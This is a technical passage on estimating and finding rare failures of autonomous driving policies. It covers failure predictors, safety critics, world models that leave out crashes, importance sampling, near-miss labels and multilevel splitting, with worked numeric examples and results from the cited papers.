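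Soft weighting needs calibrated probabilities. The earlier weight of 10 on failures turns a true risk of 7.25% into an output of 44%, which would lower the target from 8.06 to 5.6. Small errors also matter when they occur at every step, because a constant failure probability p has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total. Predicting a 1% risk per step when there is none cuts this to about 50.

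Hard stopping saves computing time, which is the reason Refaat and Ding give for it. It also avoids generating what happens after a crash, where the observation network may have little or no training data. Engineers could keep both advantages by stopping at random, with probability p at each step. In the example with a 40% risk, 40% of the imagined drives would give a target of 1.9 and 60% a target of 8.542, which would average the correct 5.89. But the individual targets would vary a lot, and the actor would still move towards the risky action whenever a drive was not stopped.

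A stopping rule cannot account for a future that the observation network does not predict. Refaat and Ding train this network to minimise squared error, so when several outcomes are possible, it tends to predict their average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the car ahead will be 15 metres away and a 10% chance that it will brake hard and be 5 metres away. The failure network then receives the average, a harmless gap of 14 metres, and never evaluates the dangerous 5-metre gap.

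Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*, criticize earlier value expansion methods for neglecting randomness. They use several networks that each predict a range of outcomes, and take a cautious estimate from the lower end of the resulting returns. For example, if three imagined drives give returns of 8.5, 8.5 and 1.9, the average is 6.3, and subtracting one standard deviation gives 3.2. The policy therefore avoids actions with uncertain outcomes, even if the networks don't agree that those actions will fail.

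Model errors can also get worse as training continues. *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that value expansion initially kept up with a competing method but gradually got worse later in training. The likely reason is that as recordings accumulated, recent ones made up a smaller share of them, so the world model became less accurate for the current policy. A failure network trained on the same recordings would probably have this problem too, because most of the failures in them would come from early, clumsy versions of the policy.

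### Termination predictors and safety critics

A network that predicts the end of an episode doesn't always predict failure, because some episodes end in success. In *InDRiVE*, for example, an episode also ends when the car reaches its destination, so a network trained to predict any ending would give a high output just before a crash or a successful arrival. This is fine for calculating returns, since the car collects no further rewards in either case. But a car that used the output to avoid dangerous trajectories would also avoid those that reach its destination.

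A safety critic is a second critic that estimates the probability of failure instead of the return. It uses the recursion for failure probability, with the next action as an extra input. The recursion lets it cover many future steps, while Refaat and Ding's failure network covers only one. In the earlier example with the states "clear" and "close", the failure network would output 5% in the "close" state, and a safety critic with a two-second horizon would output 7.25%.

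Refaat and Ding's critics combine risk and reward in a single number, so a large enough reward can outweigh a risk of failure. Suppose one action has a 10% risk of failure at step 2 and a soft target of 7.88, while a slower, safe action has a target of 7.5. The car will take the risky action. A 5-point penalty for failure would reverse the choice, but an even faster risky action could reverse it again. With a safety critic, engineers can instead exclude every action with a failure probability above, say, 1%, however large its reward.

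Such a limit requires accurate estimates of small probabilities, and the margins that Mao and colleagues calculated were too wide for this. The car also needs a fallback for when no action meets the limit.

The failure network is also used only during training. Refaat and Ding's car drives using only its actors and critics, and any failure the network missed in training has already influenced them. A safety critic, by contrast, can keep checking actions while the car is driving.

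### What the patent application can show

Waymo's patent application, filed in July 2021, is good evidence of what its engineers had designed by then, but it contains no experiments. A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for others to build it, but doesn't have to show that the invention outperforms existing methods or that the company uses it. The most detailed example in Waymo's application is a jointed agent crossing uneven terrain. The failure network is optional and appears only in the narrower claims.

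The application was published in February 2022, but that doesn't mean the patent office granted it. Patent Leaderboard's list *Khaled Refaat* includes seven patents that the office issued to Refaat in 2024, and this application isn't among them. The office could have granted it in another year, so its status is unclear.

*Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning of Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion Skills* (Refaat and Ding, 2021) describes very similar methods for training simulated characters to move over changing terrain. Refaat and Ding combined several actors and critics with value expansion, using networks that predicted the terrain, the character's state, the rewards and the probability of falling. They report that this substantially speeds up learning. The result supports the general method, but in a setting where the terrain doesn't react to the character the way other drivers react to a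 car.

The self-driving company Waabi has published a related method called Trajectory Value Learning. It learns the long-term value of candidate trajectories from a car's experience and from imagined alternatives to what the car did. The car follows the highest-value candidate for a short time, then plans again.

### World models that leave out the crash

An imagined drive can warn of a crash only if the world model can generate crashes. Most driving recordings end safely, even when they contain dangerous moments, because human drivers usually resolve them in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) tested how this affects world models. For each of 100 dashcam recordings of accidents, three world models received a single image from shortly before the collision, along with the path the camera car actually took, and had to generate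 the video that followed.

Half a second before the collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a crash in 9% and 12% of the scenes. The team's model, trained on roughly equal parts ordinary drives and accident videos, did so in 86%. In ordinary dashcam clips, it generated a false collision in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for each of the others. There were only 50 such clips, so its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model generated false collisions in more than 1% of cases.

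The new model had an advantage over Vista and GEM because the accident scenes came from the same collection as its accident videos, though not from the training portion. But most of these collisions should be visible in the image half a second before impact, so a rate of around 10% is very low for any driving model.

How the two existing models avoided the crash matters just as much for a system that evaluates actions. Often the generated car slowed down or stopped, although the input action was to keep going. In other videos, the vehicle ahead matched the car's speed, or a van in its path vanished. A failure network that checked these videos would correctly detect no collision, and the critic would get a target of 8.542 when the correct target was 1.9. If the generated car brakes on its own, the action "keep going" gets credit for the braking.

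*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) uses a world model to predict, up to 2.5 seconds ahead, what would happen if the car strictly followed its navigation instruction, for example by turning right immediately. The model receives information from more than one moment, so it can account for the speed of the surrounding traffic. Its predictions are meant to reveal conflicts between the instruction and the traffic before the car chooses a trajectory.

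The Wisconsin team also used its model to choose between trajectories. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one planner's plan succeeded and another's failed. The model generated a video of each plan, which they scored with a formula similar to the PDM score but with larger deductions for earlier collisions. The chosen plans had an average PDM score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 when Vista generated the videos and 0.959 for always choosing the better plan. If the failed plans scored close to zero, the choice was correct in about 82% of scenes with the new model and about 66% with Vista, compared with 50% for random choice.

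## Choosing test scenarios with a predictor trained on weaker drivers

A well-trained driving policy rarely crashes, even in simulation, so a failure predictor has few examples to learn from. By the time engineers have collected 500 crashes, they know the failure rate to within about 5% and have little need for a predictor.

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind got around this problem by training the predictor on the failures of earlier, worse versions of the same driver. These failures had already happened while the driver was learning, so collecting them took no extra driving. The driver is a neural network that controls a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, and a drive counts as a failure if the car hits a wall.

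### Learning from earlier versions

This predictor takes a description of how far the driver's training had progressed and 12 numbers that describe the shape of the track, rather than a driving sequence. It outputs the probability that this version of the driver will crash on this track. Testers can therefore score thousands of tracks without simulating any drives.

The predictor needs the driver's training stage as an input because its examples come from drivers of very different quality. Without this input, the predicted failure probability would be an average over all of them, which is much too high for the finished driver. Uesato and colleagues found that a later version can be less robust than an earlier one, so the prediction shouldn't always fall as training increases.

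The method works only if weak and strong versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues motivate it with a simple case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

f(x, s) = g(x) × h(s),

where g depends only on the track x and h only on the training stage s. Suppose g is 0.2 for a track with a hairpin bend and 0.004 for a gentle one, and h is 1 for an early version and 0.01 for the finished driver. The early version crashes on 20% of its drives on the hairpin track, and the finished driver on 0.2%. Collecting 100 of these crashes takes 500 drives with the early version and 50,000 with the finished one. But for both versions, the hairpin track is 50 times as dangerous as the gentle one.

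The tester needs only this ratio. If the predictor gets h wrong, all its predictions for the finished driver are off by the same factor, which changes neither the ranking of the tracks nor each track's share of the tests.

Real drivers won't follow this formula exactly. An early version might crash mostly because it can't hold its lane on a long straight, while the finished driver might crash only where a fast straight leads into a tight bend, which the early version reached too slowly to crash. The predictor can learn some of this change because the training stage is one of its inputs, but it has the fewest crashes to learn from late in training, the stage that matters most.

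### Finding a failure

To find a crash, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks, runs the finished driver on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new tracks until the car hits a wall.

Here is an invented example. On 99% of tracks, the driver crashes with a probability of 0.0001. On the other 1%, the probability is 0.09. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.000999,

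so random testing takes about 1,000 drives on average to find a crash. A sample of 1,000 tracks almost always contains at least one hard track. If the predictor recognises it, every drive has a 9% chance of a crash, and the search takes about 11 drives.

In the TORCS experiments, the guided search needed a median of 5 drives to find a crash (range 3 to 11), while random testing needed about 1,000 (range 200 to 2,700). The guided search was 198 times as efficient, and the driver probably crashed on roughly one in five of the tracks the search selected. In a second test, with a simulated humanoid that had to run without falling, random testing needed about 3,100 times as many runs as the guided search.

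The highest of 1,000 predictions is often an overestimate, just as the lowest of 64 risk estimates is often too low. This error can lead to a crash when a car is choosing a trajectory, but a tester usually wastes only one simulation. If the predictor consistently overrates one kind of harmless track, however, the search will keep selecting that kind unless the tester retrains the predictor on the new results.

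### Estimating the failure rate

Finding a crash shows that the driver can fail, but not how often. If testers counted crashes on the selected tracks, they would greatly overestimate the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash less weight, as in the earlier example where a simulated crash counted as 0.005 of an ordinary run.

Let P(x) be the normal probability of drawing track x, and Q(x) the probability that the tester chooses it. Each crash on track x counts as

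w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

crashes. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of drives. On average, it equals the true rate p for any choice of Q, as long as every track on which the driver can crash has some chance of being chosen.

The choice of Q does affect how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. The variance contributed by a single drive is

Σₓ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p²,

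where f(x) is the true failure probability on track x. Choosing a track slightly more often reduces this sum at a rate of P(x)² f(x) / Q(x)². At the optimum, the rate must be the same for all tracks, because otherwise it would help to move some tests from one track to another. It is the same for all of them when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x).

Since f is unknown, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's output in its place. In the example above, the rule gives:

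| | Easy tracks | Hard tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tracks | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Square root of failure probability | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Share × square root | 0.0099 | 0.0030 |
| Share of tests | 77% | 23% |
| Weight of one crash | 1.29 | 0.043 |

Guided testing raises the share of hard tracks in the tests from 1% to 23%. The variance per drive falls from 0.000998 to 0.000165, so the tester needs about a sixth as many drives for the same precision. Guided testing needs about 1,660 drives to bring the standard error down to 32% of the failure rate, compared with 10,000 for random testing.

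Choosing tracks in proportion to the square root of the failure probability leaves enough tests on easy tracks to measure their small contribution to the crashes. Choosing in proportion to the failure probability itself would make hard tracks 90% of the tests. Easy tracks still account for a tenth of all crashes, but the tester would run them so rarely that each crash there would count as 10. The variance would be exactly the same as with random testing, so the predictor would not reduce the number of tests needed.

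The reduction in drives depends on how safe the easy tracks are. If their failure probability were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the square-root rule would reduce the number of drives by a factor of 60, because nearly all crashes would then come from the 1% of tracks that are hard.

Testers can apply the rule without a complete list of tracks by drawing tracks at random and keeping each one with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted risk. In the example, they would keep every hard track and one in 30 easy ones. They would discard about 22 tracks for every one they keep, but drawing and scoring a track takes far less computing time than simulating a drive.

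For the TORCS driver, Uesato and colleagues needed about 750 drives to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. Even that accuracy is hard to achieve when failures are rare, because to reach it 95% of the time, random testing has to continue until the expected number of crashes is about five.

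The reduction in both tests was much smaller than for finding a single crash. The search for one crash can be limited to the most dangerous tracks, but an estimate must also include crashes on tracks that look harmless.

### Failures the predictor has never seen

A finished driver may crash in ways that its earlier versions never did, and the predictor may then give those tracks a low score. Uesato and colleagues argue that the estimate of the failure probability is still correct on average even if the predictor is poor. They also point out that random testing, the usual alternative, can miss rare failures.

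Both points are true but offer limited protection in a single test. Suppose that 0.1% of the tracks in the example have an unusual double bend on which the finished driver crashes half the time. The true failure rate is then about 0.0015. Earlier versions of the driver had no trouble on this bend, so the predictor estimates the risk at one in a million, and the square-root rule selects such a track only once in about 12,900 drives.

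In a test with 750 drives, the chance of seeing a crash on a double bend is about 3%, compared with 31% under random testing. Tests without such a crash give an estimate of around 0.001 on average, which is a third too low. If such a crash does occur, it counts as almost 13 crashes and adds 0.017 to the estimate, which is then more than ten times too high. Nearly every test therefore gives a wrong estimate, although the average over many tests is right.

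The simplest protection is to choose some of the tracks at random. If half of the tests are random, every track is chosen at least half as often as in ordinary testing, so no crash can count as more than two. The chance of seeing a double-bend crash in 750 drives rises from 3% to 18%. If there are no double bends and the predictor is right, the tester still needs 5.4 times fewer drives than with random testing alone, compared with six times fewer when none of the tests are random.

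He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, select some training scenarios for robots at random and use a risk score to select the rest. The random share gives every scenario some chance of being selected. They note that reweighting can correct for selecting a scenario too often or too rarely, but can't recover one that the software never selected.

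The TORCS results are some evidence that large blind spots are uncommon in that setting. If more than two thirds of the finished driver's crashes had been of a kind the predictor missed, most of the guided estimates would have differed from the true rate by more than a factor of three. A smaller blind spot could still have gone unnoticed. The test was also fairly simple, because the scenarios differed only in the shape of the track. City traffic has far more possible scenarios and gives a driver many more ways to fail.

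### Near misses as labels

Testers don't always have access to weaker versions of a driver. For example, a company that buys driving software may get only the finished product. Testers can also get more labels by counting near misses as well as crashes.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, do this in PtoP, a tool that tests driving software in the CARLA simulator. Each test includes 20 other road users, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, that stand still at first and then move in ways meant to cause an accident. Their starting positions make a large difference. On one CARLA map, just the test car and five other vehicles can start in 2.5 quadrillion different arrangements.

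PtoP's hazard model receives five numbers for each road user: how far ahead of the car and how far to the side it starts, two numbers for the difference in heading, and how much it overlaps with the car's lane. After each test, the software finds the moment when the road user came closest to the car and calculates a label from the five frames around it:

y = 1 − Π (1 − s_dist)(1 − s_head)(1 − s_close).

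The product runs over the five frames. The distance term s_dist is e^(−d), where d is the average distance, s_head depends on the difference in heading, and s_close is the speed at which the two approach each other, divided by the highest speed in the test. If another car drives in the same direction at an average distance of three metres, the label is 0.23 when the gap is constant and 0.75 when it closes at a fifth of the highest speed. Almost every test therefore provides some information, even without a crash.

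The weakness of such labels is that someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. According to the paper, the heading term rises when the two vehicles face the same way, but in the printed formula it rises when they face opposite ways. If the software follows the formula, an oncoming car that passes safely in its own lane gets the maximum label of 1, however far away it is. Even a well-designed label can overstate the danger when vehicles are merely close. For example, a car driving accurately through a narrow street often comes close to parked cars without hitting them. Crashes of weaker drivers are at least real failures, although a different version of the driver caused them.

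### Steering the search by the gradient

The predictor for TORCS can only choose among tracks that the tester has already drawn, whereas PtoP changes its scenarios to make them more dangerous. PtoP's hazard model is a neural network, so the software can use the model's gradient to find the direction in which a small shift in a road user's starting position raises the predicted hazard fastest.

PtoP moves road users with Stein variational gradient descent, because following the gradient alone might put them all in the same place, such as directly in front of the car. It selects the road users with the highest predicted hazard, five in the experiments, and moves them at the same time. The method moves each one towards higher hazard, using its own gradient and those of its neighbours, and pushes it away from neighbours that are too close. A final rule keeps them at least a lane's width apart.

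Liang and colleagues tested PtoP on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They ran 400 tests on each of four maps, and did this four times. They counted a test as a violation if the car hit another vehicle, crossed a solid line, ran a red light or stood still for more than 15 seconds when it could have continued. The table compares PtoP with KING, which controls the other road users in a similar way but starts them at random, and with MOSAT, which looks for dangerous scenarios by recombining earlier ones.

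| Map | PtoP | KING | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 23.1% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Highway | 18.3% | 15.2% | 15.7% |
| Countryside | 30.1% | 26.1% | 24.0% |
| City | 19.8% | 17.1% | 17.4% |

Better starting positions raised the violation rate by two to four percentage points compared with KING, but the difference was statistically significant on only two of the four maps. The hazard model covers only some kinds of violation, because its labels measure how dangerously close the car came to others, and violations also include crossed lines and long stops.

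A violation rate of 30% doesn't measure how often Apollo would fail in ordinary traffic. With importance sampling, testers can choose scenarios using almost any score, even an uncalibrated one, and still estimate that rate, because they know how much they changed each scenario's probability and can weight the results to correct for it. When PtoP moves road users along a gradient, the change in probability is unknown, so the method is useful for finding failures but can't estimate their rate.

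### Distance as a guide for a commercial truck

A simpler measure of near misses can be enough to find failures in a very reliable system. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner for autonomous trucks from Torc Robotics. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the simulation adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 simulated runs with random errors, the truck never hit the other vehicle, so a predictor would have no crashes to learn from, although the truck's failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

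The researchers used the smallest distance between the two vehicles to guide two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains a second network to choose the errors step by step, penalizing it more the further the truck stays from a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on 500 random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that led to the closest encounters, and retrains the model on those. In 300 test runs of each method, the truck crashed in 94.6% with adaptive stress testing and 3.1% with diffusion-based failure sampling.

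The diffusion model may still be more useful than adaptive stress testing, despite its lower crash rate. It found more varied failures, with sensor errors about as likely as random ones. Adaptive stress testing tends to find a single pattern and repeat it, and its errors were far less likely under the assumed sensor noise. Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided its nine collisions in the diffusion tests. In four, it would have had to brake harder than its brakes allow, so only five point to a mistake by the planner.

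A search that chooses errors at every step can react to how a run develops, unlike one that makes its choices before the run starts. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) extend importance sampling to do this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, where the sampling probabilities depend on the current state.

### Hard scenarios for training

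Bronstein and colleagues trained Waymo's difficulty model on the crashes and near misses of several planners, combining both sources of labels. They think the DeepMind approach would require too much computation for large collections of recordings, because finding the hard cases would mean repeatedly simulating the planner on every recorded drive.

The results also test the assumption that different drivers fail in related ways. Bronstein and colleagues divided their recordings into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty. The collision rate of a new planner that was not used to train the difficulty model rose clearly from the easiest group to the hardest. The planner also left the road or its route more often in the harder groups, although the model's training labels covered only collisions and near misses.

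The new planner's training data came from over 14,000 hours of driving, cut into more than five million ten-second segments. Judging by a random sample, about half of these segments showed no other moving road user. The table lists how often planners trained on different selections failed on ordinary test segments. "Any failure" includes collisions, leaving the road and leaving the route.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure |
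|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% |
| 10%, shifting gradually from all segments towards hard ones | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Hard segments are more useful than easy ones, but a planner trained on only the hardest 1% does worse overall than one trained on a random sample. The planner trained on the hardest 10% also had more trouble than usual in easy situations, which were too rare in its training data. The gradual shift mostly avoided this problem.

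In another experiment, the researchers chose segments according to the planner's current training errors and then reweighted them as in importance sampling. In the version that most strongly favored difficult segments, the hardest group supplied at least 75% of the training examples. The collision rate was 1.06% without reweighting, 1.47% with half-strength reweighting, and 1.99% with full reweighting, which is worse than training on a random sample.

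Estimating a failure rate requires reweighting, because the rate depends on how common each situation is, but here reweighting made training worse. It restores, on average, the ordinary mix of situations, in which hard ones have little influence, and a planner may learn more if dangerous situations count for more than their natural share. Reweighting also gives large weights to the few easy segments that remain, so each training step depends heavily on which of them it includes.

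For walking robots and robot arms, He and colleagues use a different compromise. They train their risk score on failures of the current policy, use it to collect difficult scenarios, and then draw training examples so that scenarios appear in roughly their original proportions. Training on difficult scenarios can still worsen performance in ordinary ones, so they also keep the original policy, and in most tests they use a risk threshold to switch between it and the retrained policy. Compared with the original policies, failure rates fell by 59% to 67% for walking and one set of arm tasks, and by 8% to 25% on tests of robots that follow written instructions.

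## Choosing which simulated runs to continue in search of rare failures

Testers can also intervene during a simulation by using multilevel splitting, which copies the runs that have become dangerous and restarts the copies mid-run with new random events. Physicists introduced the idea in the 1950s to study particle transmission. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applies it to an autonomous car that has to obey traffic rules.

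### Copying the dangerous runs

Their procedure has five steps:

1. The tester simulates N complete runs with random sensor errors.
2. A monitor scores how close each run came to breaking the rule. The tester sets a threshold that the K safest runs didn't reach, and discards those runs.
3. For each discarded run, the tester picks a survivor at random and copies it up to the first moment at which it crossed the threshold.
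4. The simulator continues the copy from that moment to the end with new random errors.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 with stricter thresholds until the threshold is the violation itself.

A copy shares its survivor's past but then continues differently. Some copies come closer to a violation than the survivor did, so the next threshold can be stricter.

The simulator has to save its complete state when it copies a run. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to network failures, each run has a checkpoint with everything needed to restart it. For a car, this includes the driving software's internal memory as well as the positions of all vehicles.

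### Scoring an unfinished run against a traffic rule

The monitor must score every partial run to find when a run crossed a threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy write the traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. For each rule, the monitor computes a number that is positive while the car obeys the rule and negative once the car breaks it.

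For example, a rule may require the car to always keep a safe distance. At each time step, the margin is the actual gap minus the required gap, and the score is the smallest margin so far. If the margins are 12, 9, 4, 6 and 8 metres, the scores are 12, 9, 4, 4 and 4. With a threshold of 5 metres, a copy of this run restarts at the third step, where the score first drops below the threshold.

More complicated rules combine the scores of their parts:

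- "A and B" gets the smaller of the two scores.
- "A or B" gets the larger one.
- "Not A" gets the score of A with the sign reversed.
- "Always A" gets the smallest score of A so far.
- "Eventually A" gets the largest score of A so far.

The monitor stores each part's score and updates it when a new state arrives, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole run. For the safe distance, it only compares the new margin with the smallest so far.

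These scores have two weaknesses. First, a rule may combine a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, so the ranking of runs depends on how engineers scale the two. Second, the method suits "always" rules much better than "eventually" rules. If a car must eventually reach an exit, every run scores badly at the start, so the copies would restart from the beginning and splitting would save nothing. All four rules in the experiments are "always" rules.

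### Multiplying the stages

A run can't break the rule without first crossing all the thresholds. The probability of a violation is therefore a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M,

where p₁ is the probability of crossing the first threshold and each later factor is the probability of crossing the next threshold for a run that has crossed the previous one. The tester estimates each factor by the share of runs that survive the stage, and multiplies the shares.

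Suppose there are five levels with a probability of 0.1 each, so the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With n runs at a level, the relative variance of the estimated share (its variance divided by the square of its true value) is

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n) = 9 / n.

If the levels are independent, their relative variances add up to about 45 / n. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so the tester needs n = 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total, most of them partial. According to *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), plain simulation needs about 1 / (pε²) runs for a relative error of ε, which is ten million here.

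*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) recommends spacing the levels so that their probabilities are equal. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sum would be 126 / n instead of 45 / n, and the total would rise to 50,400 runs. Testers rarely know these probabilities in advance, so Innes and Ramamoorthy use the runs to set each threshold.

Discarding only a few runs at a time is even more efficient. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), the relative variance then approaches −ln p / N. For a failure probability p of one in 100,000, this is 11.5 / N, so the tester needs about N = 1,150 initial runs and 13,250 partial runs for an error of 10%.

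All these figures are idealised, because in practice copies of the same run share part of their past and aren't independent. Splitting also doesn't always need the fewest simulations. For one estimate of a vehicle's safety, *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) calculates that splitting would need at least 2,973 simulations, compared with 2,296 for the paper's own method at the same precision.

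Some companies already use subset simulation, a related method that also works through levels but makes small random changes to the scenario instead of restarting runs from the middle. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said its main difficulty is the large number of variables that describe a traffic scenario.

### A lane change under four traffic rules

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested their method on a simulated motorway. The car drives at 20 metres per second in the centre lane and tries to reach 30. A stationary obstacle blocks its lane 25 metres ahead, and two slower vehicles start to change lanes within a second. Each run lasts four seconds.

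The car's controller makes a new plan at every time step, looking for the acceleration and steering that best balance eight goals, such as keeping up speed, driving smoothly and staying away from obstacles. Only the car's perception is random. A statistical model trained on 65,500 entries from nuScenes imitates the errors of a real laser-scanner detector. It determines whether the detector misses an obstacle and how far off the measured positions are.

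Splitting started with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest at each stage. The researchers compared it with 250 plain runs and with two kinds of importance sampling that make sensor errors more frequent. In the first kind, the detector always missed half of the obstacles. In the second, a neural network learned over ten stages of 250 runs which errors to produce. The table lists the estimated probability of breaking each rule.

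| Rule | Reference (100,000 plain runs) | Splitting | 250 plain runs | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% | 0.0007% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0 | practically 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0 | practically 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 | 0 |

The fixed importance sampler never gave an estimate above three in 100 million. The learned sampler produced more violations of the third rule as training went on, but its estimate fell. It had apparently concentrated on a few very unlikely combinations of errors, which add little to the estimate after reweighting.

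Splitting was the only method that gave a useful estimate for the second and third rules. For the fourth, its estimate was seven times too high. The reference value is uncertain because it is based on only about five violations, but not uncertain enough to explain the difference.

The comparison with plain simulation is biased towards splitting because it leaves out the computing time needed to replace runs. Splitting takes about 45 stages to reach a probability of 0.91%, which adds about 1,100 partial runs to the first 250. Reaching 0.0048% takes about 95 stages and 2,400 partial runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. Plain simulation also found no violations of the third rule in its five repetitions, although four or five were expected in total. The chance of finding none was about 1%.

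The estimates also varied a lot between repetitions. For the first three rules, the reported spread was 70% to 105% of the true value, whereas the idealised formula predicts about 15%. Five repetitions measure the spread only roughly, but the reported spread is close to that expected from 250 plain runs. Splitting therefore achieved much less than it could have, probably because of the score.

The method was also sensitive to K, the number of runs discarded per stage. After many rounds of copying, all the remaining runs can have the same score, so the tester has no better runs to copy and can't continue. For the fourth rule, this happened too often when K was very small or very large.

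### The failure probability as the ideal score

Splitting chooses at random which survivors to copy. This adds no error if all of them have the same chance of failing when they cross the threshold, which is the case if the score is the failure probability itself. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, derived the variance of the estimate for a large number of runs N. Their formula is equivalent to

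variance = [ −p² ln p + 2 ∫ x V(x) dx ] / N,

where x is the probability of reaching a given level and runs from p to 1. V(x) measures how much the failure probability differs among runs that have just reached that level. The first term is the same for every score. The second is zero if the score is the failure probability and positive if runs at the same level differ in risk.

The formula also bounds the variance with a bad score at about twice that of N plain runs. This worst case occurs when every run at a level is either certain to fail or certain to be safe. For a failure probability of one in 100,000, the relative variance is 11.5 / N with the ideal score, 100,000 / N with plain simulation and almost 200,000 / N with the worst score.

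Splitting only uses the score to rank situations, so the predictor doesn't need to be calibrated.

Distance is a tempting substitute for the failure probability, but it can rank runs wrongly. Here is an invented example with two runs in which a car approaches a stationary van:

- **Run A:** the car is 12 metres from the van, travelling at 8 metres per second and already braking at 6 m/s². It stops 6.7 metres short of the van.
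- **Run B:** the car is 40 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and hasn't detected the van. After 0.3 seconds it does, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 9 metres short.

A distance score ranks run A as more dangerous than run B because the car came closer to the van. A tester who uses this score discards run B and copies run A from a moment when the car was already braking, so the copies almost never crash. But the car in run B was lucky, because it would have hit the van if the detector had missed it for another half a second. Suppose the failure probability was 30% at the start of run B and never more than 0.1% in run A. A tester who ranks runs by failure probability copies run B from just before the car detected the van, and about three in ten copies crash.

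Engineers can design better scores by hand. One is the braking needed to stop in time, v² / 2d, where v is the speed and d the distance. This is 2.7 m/s² at the start of run A and 5 m/s² at the start of run B, so it correctly ranks run B as more dangerous. But it doesn't depend on whether the car has detected the van. The remaining time matters too, because a car three seconds from the van can't hit it if the test ends in one second. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) covers scores for failures with such a time limit.

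### When a poor score looks like bias

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proved that the estimate, averaged over many repetitions, is correct for any score, even a poor one, and any number of runs. Splitting copies and discards runs but doesn't change the probabilities of the random events, so every kind of failure remains possible.

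The proof applies only if the method is programmed carefully, particularly where several runs have the same score. Such ties are common in driving simulators because a copy that gets no closer to a violation keeps the score of the run it was copied from.

As with the double bends in the racing example, most tests may give an estimate that is too low, even though the estimates are right on average. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias". In their experiments, too few repetitions sometimes led to confidence intervals that didn't overlap between different scores. They recommend comparing estimates from different scores, since they should agree on average. In the van example, a tester could repeat the test with required braking instead of distance as the score. A large difference between the two estimates would suggest that at least one score needs more runs.

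### Learning the score from earlier runs

Chemists have a similar problem when they simulate reactions. The ideal score for splitting is what they call the committor, the probability that a molecule reaches a new state before it falls back to the old one. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) learns the committor from simulation data. A few observed transitions were enough to learn an efficient score, and the results were much more precise than with a score designed by hand.

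In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) start without any observed transitions. They train a neural network on data from around the old and new states and use its output as the first score. Splitting then produces runs that get further, and they retrain the network on all of these runs, including the unsuccessful ones. They repeat this until the network's predictions hardly change. They compare the probabilities on a logarithmic scale because most are close to 0 or 1. On this scale, the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 is as large as that between 1% and 100%.

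The same cycle would make sense for cars. The first score could be a rule margin or a predictor trained on weaker drivers, and each round of splitting would supply more dangerous situations for training. But Pigeon and colleagues tested their method only on simple two-dimensional problems, and parts of it don't transfer directly. Their loss function relies on a known equation for the molecule's random motion, and a driving simulator that contains neural networks has no such equation. They also start some runs in the new state and wait for the molecule to return, but a crashed car doesn't go back to normal driving.

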